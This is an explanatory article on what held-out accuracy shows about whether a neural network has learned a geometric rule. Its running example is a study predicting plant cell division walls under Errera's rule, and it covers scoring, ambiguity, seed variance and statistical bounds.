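# Testing whether a neural network has learned a geometric rule: what accuracy on unseen shapes shows

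## What does it mean for a network to have learned a geometric rule?

A geometric rule is a function that determines the right answer for a shape from its geometry alone. Counting the sides of a polygon follows such a rule, since colour, size and position on the page don't affect the count. Other examples are telling whether a point lies inside a closed curve, judging whether two shapes are the same, and cutting a solid body into equal halves with the smallest possible dividing surface. Researchers train neural networks on such tasks by giving them example shapes together with the right answers. A network that does well may have learned the rule, or it may have learned something much narrower that happens to give the same answers on the shapes it was given. Most of the evidence for telling these cases apart comes from held-out shapes, which researchers keep out of training and use only for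 testing.

### Training, testing and the gap between them

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after a simple step such as replacing negative values with zero. For a network that works on images, the input is the list of pixel values, and the output might be one label for the whole image or a label for every pixel.

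Training sets the network's weights. They start out random, so the output for the first example is usually wrong. A formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the right answer, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After thousands of rounds, the answers on the training examples tend to be good. Nobody writes the rule into the network, so researchers can't look it up in a line of code afterwards and have only the weights, often millions of them, to examine.

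Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. High accuracy on the training examples is weak evidence that a network has learned a rule. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains why with two students who prepare for an exam using old papers. Ellie memorises every answer, so she scores 100% if the old questions come back but may be unable to answer new ones. Irene has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and she scores 90% on old and new questions alike. Deep neural networks can memorise as Ellie does, because they are flexible enough to fit even random labels. A network could therefore score perfectly on the training shapes whether it had found the right pattern or no pattern at all.

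The remedy is to hold back some of the data, which Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Researchers usually split their data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to make decisions along the way, such as when to stop training or which version of the network to keep. They use the test set only at the end, to get the final score. In an example from UBC's course notes, *Machine Learning Fundamentals*, a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) guesses from longitude and latitude whether a city is in Canada or the United States. It scored 100% on the cities used to build it and 71% on the rest. The difference, here 29 percentage points, is the train-test gap, and the same logic applies to a neural network.

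Researchers normally shuffle the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so the test score estimates how well the model will do on new examples from the same source. According to the textbook chapter, the score can't be used to predict how well the model will do on examples from a different source without some further assumption.

### The running example: where a plant cell puts its new wall

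Plant cells sit inside stiff walls and cannot move past one another, so the layout of a growing tissue depends heavily on where each dividing cell puts its new wall. Durrmeyer, Palauqui and Andrey (2025), in *Deep learning of geometrical cell division rules*, trained networks to predict that wall from the shape of the mother cell alone. The input is a 3D image that marks which voxels (3D pixels) belong to the mother cell. The network labels each of those voxels 1 or 2, one label for each daughter cell. The predicted wall is the surface where the two labels meet, and it can be flat or curved.

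The best-known rule for this task is Errera's rule, under which a cell divides into two equal volumes along the wall of smallest area. In a brick-shaped cell, that wall runs straight across the middle of the long side. *Stochasticity in the symmetric division of plant cells* (Besson and Dumais, 2014) recounts that the Belgian botanist Léo Errera originally wrote, in the 1880s, that a new wall tends to take the form of a weightless liquid film. His student de Wildeman allowed that several such walls could be possible in one cell, and a contemporary, Berthold, insisted on the smallest area. The requirement of equal halves was also added later, according to *Using cellzilla for plant growth simulations at the cellular level*, which describes a program for simulating plant tissue. The modern version prevailed because testing the rule requires a definite prediction.

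Biologists usually test for a geometric rule by choosing one, computing the walls it implies when cells divide, and comparing them with real walls. If the walls don't match, the chosen rule is wrong, but another geometric rule may still hold. Durrmeyer and colleagues give an example from the embryo of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant common in laboratories. A 2014 model with flat walls could not reproduce the unequal divisions that take the embryo from 8 cells to 16. A 2019 model that allowed curved walls reproduced them by using the smallest wall through the cell's centre. A network that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to choose a rule in advance. If it can predict the walls of cells it wasn't trained on, that is some reason to think that a rule relates a cell's shape to its wall, even if nobody has written that rule down.

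Durrmeyer and colleagues used a UNet, a type of network that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox introduced in *U-Net* (2015) for medical and biological images. It shrinks the image in stages, so that deeper layers take in larger regions, then enlarges it in stages, copying in finer detail from the matching shrinking stage. For the controlled tests, they generated cuboids and ellipsoids by computer, with 500 shapes in each dataset: 400 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. They also trained networks on real embryo cells.

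### Three explanations of a right answer

A trained network that labels a new cuboid correctly may be relying on stored examples. Among 400 training cuboids there will often be one with nearly the same proportions, so a network that copies the wall of the nearest neighbour, or blends the walls of several neighbours, will be about right. Psychologists call this exemplar-based generalisation, as opposed to rule-based generalisation.

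In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) designed a small experiment to separate learning a rule from comparing with stored examples. A learner sees a green diamond called a "dax", and a purple circle and a purple diamond both called "feps", and then has to name a green circle. A learner looking for a rule would notice that diamonds can have either name, conclude that shape is irrelevant and answer "dax". Resemblance alone doesn't settle the answer, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps. In a numerical version of the task, ordinary neural networks fell between a purely rule-based model and a purely similarity-based one, and the larger networks were closer to the similarity-based model. So it may be wrong to ask whether a given network uses stored examples or a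 rule, since it can do some of each.

The network may instead rely on a feature specific to one shape family, meaning a set of shapes made from the same recipe. For example, it could in principle use a cuboid's corners to place the wall. It would then generalise to cuboids unlike any in the training set, but not to another family such as ellipsoids, which have no corners.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy case in which this goes badly wrong. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects around, it fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned the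 positions. It could also have counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and that would have passed the same test. They call a cue of this kind a shortcut. (A network can also end up with a rival rule, one that is properly geometric but different from the intended one.)

The remaining explanation is that the network computes the rule itself. It would then give the right answer for a cuboid, an ellipsoid and a lumpy embryo cell for the same reason.

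Geirhos and colleagues group the functions a network could compute into nested sets. Some functions fit the training shapes. Some of those also fit new shapes from the same family, which rules out pure memorisation, and only some of those fit shapes from outside the family. A test on new cuboids cannot distinguish between functions that agree on cuboids, however many cuboids the researcher tries. The training data doesn't determine which function was intended either. In the stars-and-moons pictures, position was a valid way to sort the objects, although people expect the sorting to go by shape.

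### Agreeing with a rule and computing it

"The network has learned Errera's rule" can mean that the network predicts the same walls as the rule, which is a claim about behaviour. It can also be a claim about mechanism, that the network finds those walls the way the rule does, by something like comparing the areas of the walls that cut the cell in half.

The cell-division study contains a good illustration, in the methods Durrmeyer and colleagues used to produce their right answers. For cuboids and ellipsoids they did not search for the smallest wall. They put a plane through the centre at right angles to the longest axis, which in these bodies comes to the same thing. Real cells are too irregular for that, so there they used an algorithm that gives every voxel a random label and then keeps changing labels so as to shrink the area of contact between the two halves. On a brick both methods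 should lead to the same wall, yet they have hardly a step in common. (On a strongly bent cell they could come apart, so in this case the difference in mechanism is also a difference in behaviour that only an unusual shape would bring out.)

Trained networks with the same accuracy can also differ in how they compute the answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, trained 30 networks to track whether the number of ones in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of internal units that carried the answer in each network. They replaced a group's activity with its activity on another input and checked whether the output switched to the answer for that other input more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

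*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares the internal structure of two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from ordinary training with that skull as the target. Every internal unit also responds to every pixel, so Kumar and colleagues could draw each unit's activity as a picture. The evolved network was fairly orderly, handling regularities of the image once and reusing them. In the trained network, the same regularities were split into redundant pieces and entangled with one another. No test of behaviour could have revealed this difference, because the two networks gave the same output for every input.

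How much the mechanism matters depends on what someone wants from the network. Behaviour is enough for predicting where cells will put their walls. A biologist who hopes to read a new division rule out of the network needs the mechanism, and Durrmeyer and colleagues concede that this remains hard with a few million weights. The mechanism also matters indirectly for prediction. If a network compares areas and volumes, that is a reason to expect it to be right about shapes nobody has tried, and a list of past successes does not provide that reason.

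### How many shapes the claim covers

Even claims about a network's behaviour vary in strength. The weakest is that the network agrees with the rule on most shapes of one family. Durrmeyer and colleagues make this kind of claim when they conclude from their first experiment that a UNet can learn Errera's rule "on cuboid shapes".

"Most" here depends on how often the recipe produces each kind of shape. The cuboids in the study had an elongation (the longest axis divided by the middle one) from 1 to 3, with every value equally likely, so only 5% of the family has an elongation below 1.1. A network that was wrong about all of those and right about the rest would still be right 95% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that, to do well on a test set, a function needs to be approximately correct only on the part of its domain that accounts for most of the examples.

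A wider claim is that the network agrees with the rule on most shapes in many families, such as cuboids, ellipsoids and the cells of a plant embryo. This is much more informative, because a feature found only in cuboids would not help the network with the other two families. The claim still covers only the families that someone chose to include.

The widest claim is that the network agrees with the rule on every shape, and only this claim should be called "universal". A single failure refutes it, unlike a claim about most shapes. It also covers dumbbells, rings and other bodies that no recipe on the list would produce. Some shapes have no single right answer. In a perfect ball, every flat wall through the centre has the same area, so a network should count as agreeing with Errera's rule if it picks any of them.

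A claim that a real network has learned a rule for "every shape" needs a limit. Durrmeyer and colleagues gave the units in their network's deepest layer a window 140 voxels wide, chosen to be larger than their largest cell. No unit would take in the whole of a cell several times that size, and cutting a body into equal halves requires information about all of it. At best, then, a universal claim about this network covers every shape up to a certain size, drawn at a certain resolution.

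## What does an accuracy score measure, and what does its spread add?

Before anyone can count the shapes a network gets right, each shape needs a score. Durrmeyer and colleagues use the share of the mother cell's voxels that the network labels correctly, with one adjustment. The labels 1 and 2 are only names for the daughter cells, so a network that put the wall in exactly the right place but swapped the names would get every voxel wrong. They therefore compare each prediction with the target twice, once as it stands and once with the daughters' names swapped, and keep the better result. If *a* is the share of matching voxels in the first comparison, the share in the second is 1 − *a*, which gives

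accuracy = max(*a*, 1 − *a*).

### How wrong can a wall be at 95%?

Under this formula, the lowest possible accuracy is 50%. When the cell should divide equally, a network that draws no wall, leaving the whole cell as one daughter, scores 50%. So does a network that draws the wall lengthwise through a brick-shaped cell instead of across it. Drawing no wall scores higher when the division should be unequal, for example 75% when the smaller daughter should take up a quarter of the cell.

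A wall that cuts a cell in half in a random direction scores above the floor on average. When two flat walls pass through the centre of a ball and meet at an angle *t*, in radians, the voxels on which they disagree fill two opposite wedges, like segments of an orange, that together take up *t*/π of the ball. The walls agree on the remaining 1 − *t*/π, which is 75% at 45° and 50% at 90°. The average angle between a randomly directed wall and the target is 1 radian, or about 57°, so the average accuracy is 1 − 1/π, or about 68%. On a flat disc, every angle from 0° to 90° is equally likely, so the average is 75%.

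Long cells are more lenient still. Tilting a wall about its centre changes the labels only near the middle, and most of a long cell's voxels lie further out. Seen from the side, the mislabelled part of a brick consists of two triangles. Its share of the volume is tan *t* / 4*e*, where *e* is the brick's length divided by its width in the direction of the tilt. For a brick twice as long as wide and a tilt of 20°, that comes to 4.5%, so a visibly crooked wall still scores about 95%. (An ellipsoid with the same proportions gives 94%.)

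| Tilt of the wall | Extra wall area | Accuracy, length = width | Accuracy, length = 2 × width | Accuracy, length = 3 × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| 20° | 6% | 91% | 95% | 97% |
| 45° | 41% | 75% | 88% | 92% |

Every wall in the table cuts the brick into equal halves but breaks Errera's rule, because the straight wall has less area. In the longest brick, a wall with 41% more area than the straight one still scores 92%.

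In their first experiment, Durrmeyer and colleagues found accuracies generally above 95% on the training cuboids. They called this high based on a calibration. In three cuboids and three ellipsoids, they moved the correct wall sideways by stripping layers of voxels from one daughter, and recorded how the accuracy fell. They later did the same with observed divisions in embryo cells. In a brick 60 voxels long, a shift of 3 voxels lowers the accuracy by 5 percentage points. A wall with 95% accuracy could equally be parallel to the correct one and slightly off centre, or centred and tilted by 20°, but the calibration included no tilted walls, so a reader who relies on it will picture only the first.

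These two errors break different parts of Errera's rule. A shifted wall makes the daughters unequal (45 to 55 in the example), while a tilted wall keeps them equal but has too large an area. Reporting the daughters' volumes as well as the accuracy can separate the two errors. Durrmeyer and colleagues did this when they trained a network on real embryo cells that a computer had divided by Errera's rule. The smaller daughter's predicted share of the volume stayed close to one half, even though some cells had low accuracy, so they attributed the large errors to where the wall lay, not to the daughters' relative volumes.

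Another option is to measure distances between boundaries. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), which compares networks that outline structures in medical scans, reports measures of overlap and of distance, including the 95th percentile of the distances between the predicted and true boundaries. A distance measure applied to the dividing wall alone would detect a tilt as easily in a long cell as in a short one, because the edge of the 20° wall is 18% of the cell's width from its correct position, however long the cell is.

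### Counting pixels and counting shapes

*Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* (2021) shows how much the choice of score matters. Villalobos, Štih and colleagues trained networks to label every pixel of an image as inside or outside a closed curve. Their per-pixel accuracy is the share of correct pixels, calculated separately for the inside and the outside and then averaged. Without that step, a network could score well by answering "outside" everywhere, since the two regions differ in size. Their per-image accuracy counts an image as correct only if every pixel off the curve has the right label.

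Villalobos and colleagues compared five network designs on new curves of the kind used in training. Per-pixel accuracy ranged from about 96% to 100%. Per-image accuracy was close to 100% for three of the designs, including a UNet, and much lower for the other two. The researchers then dropped the per-pixel score for the rest of the study. That score was of little use because a 42-by-42 image has 1,764 pixels, so a network that mislabeled one pixel in every image would label over 99.9% of pixels correctly and have a per-image accuracy of zero.

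The strict score suits the inside-outside task, where a correct method makes no mistakes, but it would be too strict for cell division. A wall that is one voxel off is practically correct, and the voxel grid doesn't determine exactly where a slanted wall runs. Counting the cells whose predicted wall lies within a stated angle and distance of the target would be a sensible compromise. Durrmeyer and colleagues don't give this count, but they do plot the accuracy of every test shape, which is the next most useful information.

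A mean accuracy score alone doesn't show how errors are spread across shapes. Suppose a network has a mean accuracy of 95% on 50 test cuboids. It might score 95% on each of them, with every wall slightly crooked. Or it might score 100% on 45 and 50% on the other five, where it puts the wall at right angles to the target. The first network has learned something close to the rule. The second seems to have learned the rule but to fail on certain shapes, so the obvious next step is to examine those five.

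### When the rule allows more than one wall

For the cuboids divided by Errera's rule, most test accuracies were high, with a tail of low ones. Durrmeyer and colleagues plotted accuracy against elongation, the ratio of the longest axis to the middle one, and found that accuracy dropped markedly at low elongation. These cuboids are ambiguous, or nearly so, because their two best walls have similar areas. A wall across the longest axis has an area equal to the product of the other two axes, and a wall across the middle axis is larger by a factor equal to the elongation. At an elongation of 1.05 the second-best wall is only 5% larger than the best, and at 1 the two are equally good.

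The score does not account for how close the possible walls are in area. The target is always the wall across the longest axis, so a network that chose the second-best wall in the 1.05 cuboid would score 50%, the same as for drawing no wall. The 20° wall in the brick twice as long as wide scored 95%, although it also halves the cell and exceeds the minimum area by about the same margin, 6%. In a ball, even a network that followed Errera's rule perfectly would average only 68% if the target were picked at random from the equally good walls.

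Some of the network's predictions for these cuboids were accurate or were plausible alternatives, but others mixed two walls, which no version of the rule allows. Such mixtures can arise when a cell has a square outline from above, where one valid wall separates left from right and the other separates top from bottom. Suppose label 1 goes to the left half in one division and to the top half in the other. The top left quarter then has label 1 in both divisions, the bottom right quarter has label 2 in both, and the labels of the other two quarters differ. The training data therefore contain nearly identical shapes whose target walls are at right angles to each other. Because a confident wrong label produces a large loss, the network minimizes its expected loss by predicting confidently in the two quarters where the divisions agree and giving intermediate probabilities in the others. Small differences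 then determine the labels of the uncertain voxels, and the wall can come out slanted or ragged.

A diagonal wall through that square agrees with either valid wall on 75% of the cell, but the two valid walls agree with each other on only 50%. So in an ambiguous cell, this accuracy formula scores a blend of the two right answers higher than the right answer that the researchers happened not to choose.

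Equivariance, the property that turning a cell turns the predicted wall with it, creates a more general obstacle. Durrmeyer and colleagues rotated the training images at random to give their network this property. But turning a square cell by 90° leaves the image unchanged, so a network that always gives one answer per image must predict the same wall as before. Equivariance requires the wall to turn by 90°, and no single flat wall between the sides can meet both conditions. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) describes a solution in which the network receives an extra input, drawn at random from a suitable set, that allows it to pick one of the equally valid outputs. The network in the cell-division study has no such input.

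### One long cuboid and the names of its halves

Ambiguity between walls can't explain every low score. One test cuboid was clearly elongated, so it had a single best wall, but the network's accuracy on it was still low. Durrmeyer and colleagues rotated this cuboid through a series of angles and found that the network predicted the wall accurately at most of them, but much less accurately at one orientation.

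They trace the drop to the daughters' labels. A brick looks the same after half a turn end over end, so the network must give the same labels before and after. If the left half has label 1 at the start, the left half still has label 1 at the end, but that is now the other end of the brick, so the labels must have swapped ends during the turn. The accuracy formula ignores a complete swap, but it doesn't correct for a partial one, where only some of the voxels have switched, and that can happen close to the angle at which the labels swap.

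Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2019), in *FSPool*, described the same difficulty in a different setting and named it the responsibility problem. Their networks had to reproduce the corners of a regular polygon, with each output responsible for one corner. Turning a square by 90° leaves the set of corners unchanged, so each output must end up responsible for the same position as before, and therefore for a different corner. At some angle during the turn, all the outputs have to jump at once. Neural networks normally compute functions without jumps, and standard designs never got the error close to zero on this seemingly trivial task. Zhang and colleagues got the error close to zero by letting the network sort the points and reuse the sorting order when producing its output. Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2023), in *The Responsibility Problem in Neural Networks with Unordered Targets*, later proved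 that such networks have uncountably many of these jumps.

The failure on the long cuboid is therefore weak evidence about whether the network has learned Errera's rule, since the difficulty comes from having to number two interchangeable halves. The error still matters to anyone who wants to use the predictions. It is easy to miss, because a test set that shows each shape at one angle will include such a case only by luck.

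### Allowing for several right answers

Both kinds of low score arise partly because the study trains and tests its network with one fixed target per cell. Durrmeyer and colleagues suggest two remedies. When the rule is known, researchers could score how well a predicted wall obeys the rule instead of how closely it resembles a reference wall. For Errera's rule, this would mean checking the daughters' volumes and comparing the wall's area with the smallest possible area. Alternatively, researchers could give each cell several reference walls, much as the present formula allows for two ways of naming the daughters.

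Scoring against the rule seems better where possible, because a 5% excess in area then counts the same in any cell. It isn't possible for the observed divisions of embryo cells, because their rule is unknown. Using several reference walls would avoid penalizing valid alternatives, but it would also raise the score's floor. In the square cell with both walls allowed, any straight cut through the centre gets at least 75%. Changing the score alone also wouldn't remove the blends, because a network will still produce them if its training penalizes valid alternatives. For rules that involve chance, where the same shape can divide in different ways, Durrmeyer and colleagues propose switching to networks that generate varied outputs, such as diffusion models.

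Real cells show a similar pattern. In the outer upper part of the 16-cell embryo, predictions tended to be less accurate and more variable for less elongated cells, and several predicted walls mixed orientations that occur in real divisions. Ambiguity is one possible reason. Another is that the network had too few examples to learn from, since divisions in that region vary and the study had only 72 of them.

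### The spread across training runs

All the accuracies so far describe the spread over shapes for one trained network. Training the same design again gives a different network, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Researchers can fix both with a number called the seed. Every reported score therefore also has a spread over training runs.

The spread across seeds tends to be small on ordinary test sets. *LUMA* (2026), a comparison of networks that label the pixels of photographs, retrained five configurations with three seeds each on standard benchmarks. The average standard deviation was between 0.1 and 0.5 points, depending on the benchmark, so a single run is enough for any comparison in which the scores differ by several points.

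In *Learning Abstract Classes using Deep Learning* (2016), Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater gave early evidence that this stability can mislead. They trained the image classifier GoogLeNet to tell horizontal shapes from vertical ones, repeating each training run ten times with freshly generated images. In the hardest test, the networks trained on the outlines of random shapes and then classified shapes filled with a texture that ran at right angles to the shape. Results ranged from perfect accuracy to guessing, and the spread became extreme with more training images. Training loss did not predict these differences, since networks with a lower loss did no better on the textured shapes.

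McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, ran the same kind of check on a much larger scale with language. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On new examples of the usual kind, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. Guessing would have given 50%, so most of the copies were making a systematic error, probably answering "yes" whenever the two sentences shared their words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation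 Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts a follow-up by other researchers, who found that the copies that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words, which the usual test could not distinguish, sit in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights.

Newer work with many more runs suggests that such a split is common when a test goes beyond the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The average fell between the clusters, so few networks scored near it. Marking a whole sum wrong for one wrong digit can produce clusters by itself, but the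 split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a graded measure of error.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training examples fitted two rules equally well: the string has as many opening as closing brackets, or the brackets are also properly nested. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training. On strings where the rules disagree, most networks clustered around one rule or the other, and a small group classified strings by their first symbol alone. The number of layers and a training setting that keeps weights small influenced the outcome most, but the random seed also mattered.

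Not every task beyond the training data is this unstable. In *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), generative models had to learn whether a count is odd or even within groups of elements. With groups of four, repeated runs learned the rule at nearly the same point in training. With groups of six, only one of three runs of one design succeeded, even with 65,536 training examples. The instability was concentrated near the limit of what the networks could learn. The spread also depends on what researchers measure. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which an image classifier's accuracy varied by at most 0.5 points across 50 seeds. The paper itself found a gap of 83 points between the best and worst of ten seeds when measuring certified robustness, a guarantee that small changes to an input won't alter the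 answer.

However, some of the difference between runs comes from the particular examples in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small language task. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation with unlimited test examples was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality. On a test set of 50 cuboids, each shape changes the accuracy by 2 percentage points, and two networks that differ by a couple of shapes may be equally good.

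The number of runs needed depends on the claim. One success shows that a network of a given design can learn to predict a rule's answers on some set of shapes. Showing that the design does so reliably takes more runs than most studies make. If one run in ten fails, three runs have only a 27% chance of including a failure, and it takes 29 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

For the computer-generated cells, Durrmeyer and colleagues trained one network for each combination of shape family and rule. Their statistical tests on these networks compare accuracies across shapes, and as *Medical Image Segmentation* points out, a p-value from a single run reflects variation across images, not across runs. For the embryo cells, they trained ten networks per group, each on a different nine-tenths of the cells, and the networks' average accuracies varied little. This gives some reason to expect that the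 ten networks would perform similarly on new cells from the same group. It gives little reason to expect the same on unfamiliar shapes, because the copies of BERT were just as consistent on familiar examples but differed on unfamiliar ones.

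## What does a small gap between training and test accuracy show?

Durrmeyer and colleagues compared training and test accuracy for four networks and found no significant difference for any of them. They concluded that the networks could apply the learned rules equally well to shapes they had not seen. A small gap is evidence against the simplest kind of memorisation, because a network that could only look up its 400 training shapes would have no answer for a new one. However, a test on 50 shapes is too small to show that the networks perform equally well on new shapes, and even a gap of zero can arise when a network has not learned a rule.

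### The within-family result

The four networks cover every combination of two shape families, cuboids and ellipsoids, with two rules, Errera's rule and the "Anti-Hertwig" rule, which Durrmeyer and colleagues devised. Under the Anti-Hertwig rule, the wall cuts the cell in half at right angles to its shortest axis. In a brick lying flat, this wall is horizontal. It is the largest of the three walls that pass through the centre parallel to a face, while Errera's rule picks the smallest. Success with both rules suggests that the network design does not simply favour small walls.

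Like the elongation, each shape's flatness (the middle axis divided by the shortest) is drawn uniformly from 1 to 3, so the cuboids range from cubes to slabs nine times as long as they are thick. The volume is drawn uniformly from 24,000 to 120,000 voxels. Each network had its own dataset of 500 shapes.

Durrmeyer and colleagues compared the 400 training accuracies with the 50 test accuracies using a Wilcoxon test for unpaired samples. This amounts to pairing every training shape with every test shape, 20,000 pairs in all, and counting how often the training shape has the higher accuracy. The share of such pairs, with ties counting half, estimates the probability that a random training shape has a higher accuracy than a random test shape (Happ, Bathke and Brunner, 2018, *Optimal Sample Size Planning for the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-Test*). This probability is 50% if the network does equally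 well on both sets.

The P value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both sets of accuracies came from the same distribution. A reader can estimate the split from the P value, but not which set was higher.

| Shapes | Rule | P value | Pairings won by the set that was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuboids | Errera | 0.34 | about 54% |
| Ellipsoids | Errera | 0.17 | about 56% |
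| Cuboids | Anti-Hertwig | 0.64 | about 52% |
| Ellipsoids | Anti-Hertwig | 0.52 | about 53% |

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

None of these differences is significant by the usual convention, which requires a P value below 0.05. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, say that reading such a result as "no difference" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. A P value can be high because any real difference is negligible, or because the sample was too small or too variable to reveal a difference that matters. Halsey (2025) likewise argues in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a P value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no difference, but never evidence for it.

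With these sample sizes, the test could easily have missed a small difference. By a standard approximation that Happ and colleagues discuss, the training shape would need to have the higher accuracy in about 62% of the pairings for the test to have an 80% chance of giving a significant result. If both sets of accuracies followed bell curves of the same width, their averages would then differ by a little under half a standard deviation.

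The test is worse at detecting a few serious failures. Suppose a network does as well on 90% of new shapes as on its training shapes, but on the other 10% it scores lower than on any training shape. Training shapes then score higher in only 55% of the pairings, and the test detects the difference about one time in five. Larger failures on those shapes would be no easier to detect, because the test uses only the order of the accuracies. This is a serious weakness for checking whether a network has learned a rule, since rare failures are often the best clue that it hasn't.

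Tomek and colleagues recommend equivalence testing for researchers who want to show that two groups are practically the same. The researchers choose the largest difference they consider negligible, for example 2 percentage points of accuracy. They then run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true difference is above +2 points and one of the hypothesis that it is below −2 points. If they reject both hypotheses, they can conclude that the groups are equivalent within that margin. Checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin leads to the same decision.

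With 400 training shapes and 50 test shapes, the 90% interval for the share of pairings extends about 7 percentage points on either side of the observed share. An observed share of exactly 50% would therefore be consistent with any true share from 43% to 57%. Narrowing the interval to 3 points on either side would take about 670 test shapes, which would be easy to arrange for cuboids and ellipsoids because a computer can generate as many as needed.

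### What 50 test shapes can establish

The test accuracies are also informative without any comparison with the training set. Suppose researchers count any accuracy below 90% as a failure, and a network has no failures on 50 test shapes. If its true failure rate is *r*, the probability of this result is (1 − *r*)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is 5.8%. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5.8%. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives the general version. For *m* test examples without an error and an accepted risk δ of being wrong, the bound on *r* is the solution of

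(1 − *r*)ᵐ = δ.

Lowering the bound on the failure rate to 1% takes 299 shapes without a failure. When no shape fails, the bound at 95% confidence is approximately 3 divided by the number of shapes. One failure in 50 shapes raises the bound to about 9%, and five failures raise it to about 20%. The bounds for tests with failures are more relevant to the cell-division study, where the cuboid test set included some low accuracies.

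These bounds are too loose to rule out a systematic weakness. A network that failed only on the 5% of cuboids with an elongation below 1.1 would have about an 8% chance of making no errors on 50 test shapes.

For the average accuracy, a common tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states and proves. Take *n* independent values that all lie between *a* and *b*. The probability that their average differs from the true mean by ε or more is at most

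2 exp(−2*n*ε² / (*b* − *a*)²).

Cell-division accuracies lie between 0.5 and 1, so *b* − *a* is 0.5. For 50 shapes and 95% confidence, ε is 0.096, so the average test accuracy is within about 10 percentage points of the average over the whole family. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 4,600 shapes.

Hoeffding's inequality gives such a wide interval because it covers the worst case, in which accuracy on each shape is either 100% or at the 50% floor. If the accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points, an ordinary 95% interval for the average of 50 shapes would extend only about 1.4 points either way. This narrower interval is usually more realistic, but it is reliable only if the sample includes a fair share of the shapes on which the network fails badly.

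The 400 training accuracies can't tighten any of these bounds, because the bounds apply only to a network that was fixed before anyone drew the test shapes. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains why the network must be fixed first. For any one fixed network, only a small proportion of possible datasets would give a misleading accuracy. But different networks have different misleading datasets, and training selects a network because it fits the dataset at hand, so it may select one for which that dataset is misleading.

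The bounds also require the test shapes to be independent draws from the same distribution as the shapes the claim is about. Langford describes this as the only assumption in the theory that researchers can't verify. They can guarantee it for computer-generated cuboids because they wrote the program that draws the shapes, but the conclusion then covers only what that program draws. Perfect walls in ten thousand test cuboids would give no bound on the failure rate for ellipsoids, bent cells or cuboids with an elongation of 4. The assumption is less secure for embryo cells, because cells from the same embryo may resemble one another and a random split can put some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

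### How a small gap can arise without a rule

A program that copied the wall of the most similar training cuboid would do well in this family, because elongation, flatness and volume specify everything about a cuboid except its orientation. If the ranges of these three quantities are scaled to the same length, the training cuboid nearest to a new one is typically about an eighth as far away as a random training cuboid. If all the cuboids had the same orientation, the copied wall would be exactly right, because it would pass through the centre at right angles to the same axis.

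Random rotation makes copying harder, because the program must also match the orientation, but it gives the program more examples to copy from. If training showed each cuboid at 1,000 random orientations, one of them would typically be within about 9° of any new orientation. In the table of tilted walls above, a wall tilted by 10° still scores between 96% and 99%.

The Wilcoxon result counts against exact copying from rotated shapes. An exact copier would score 100% on every image it had stored and slightly less on new ones, and the test would easily detect that consistent difference. It would not detect a network that blends the walls of many neighbours. No single stored shape has much influence on a blend, so such a network would do about equally well on training and test shapes. A within-family test is therefore more informative for families that take many numbers to describe. In a family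 with 20 independent numbers, the nearest of 400 training shapes is still more than half as far away as a random one, so copying from it would help little.

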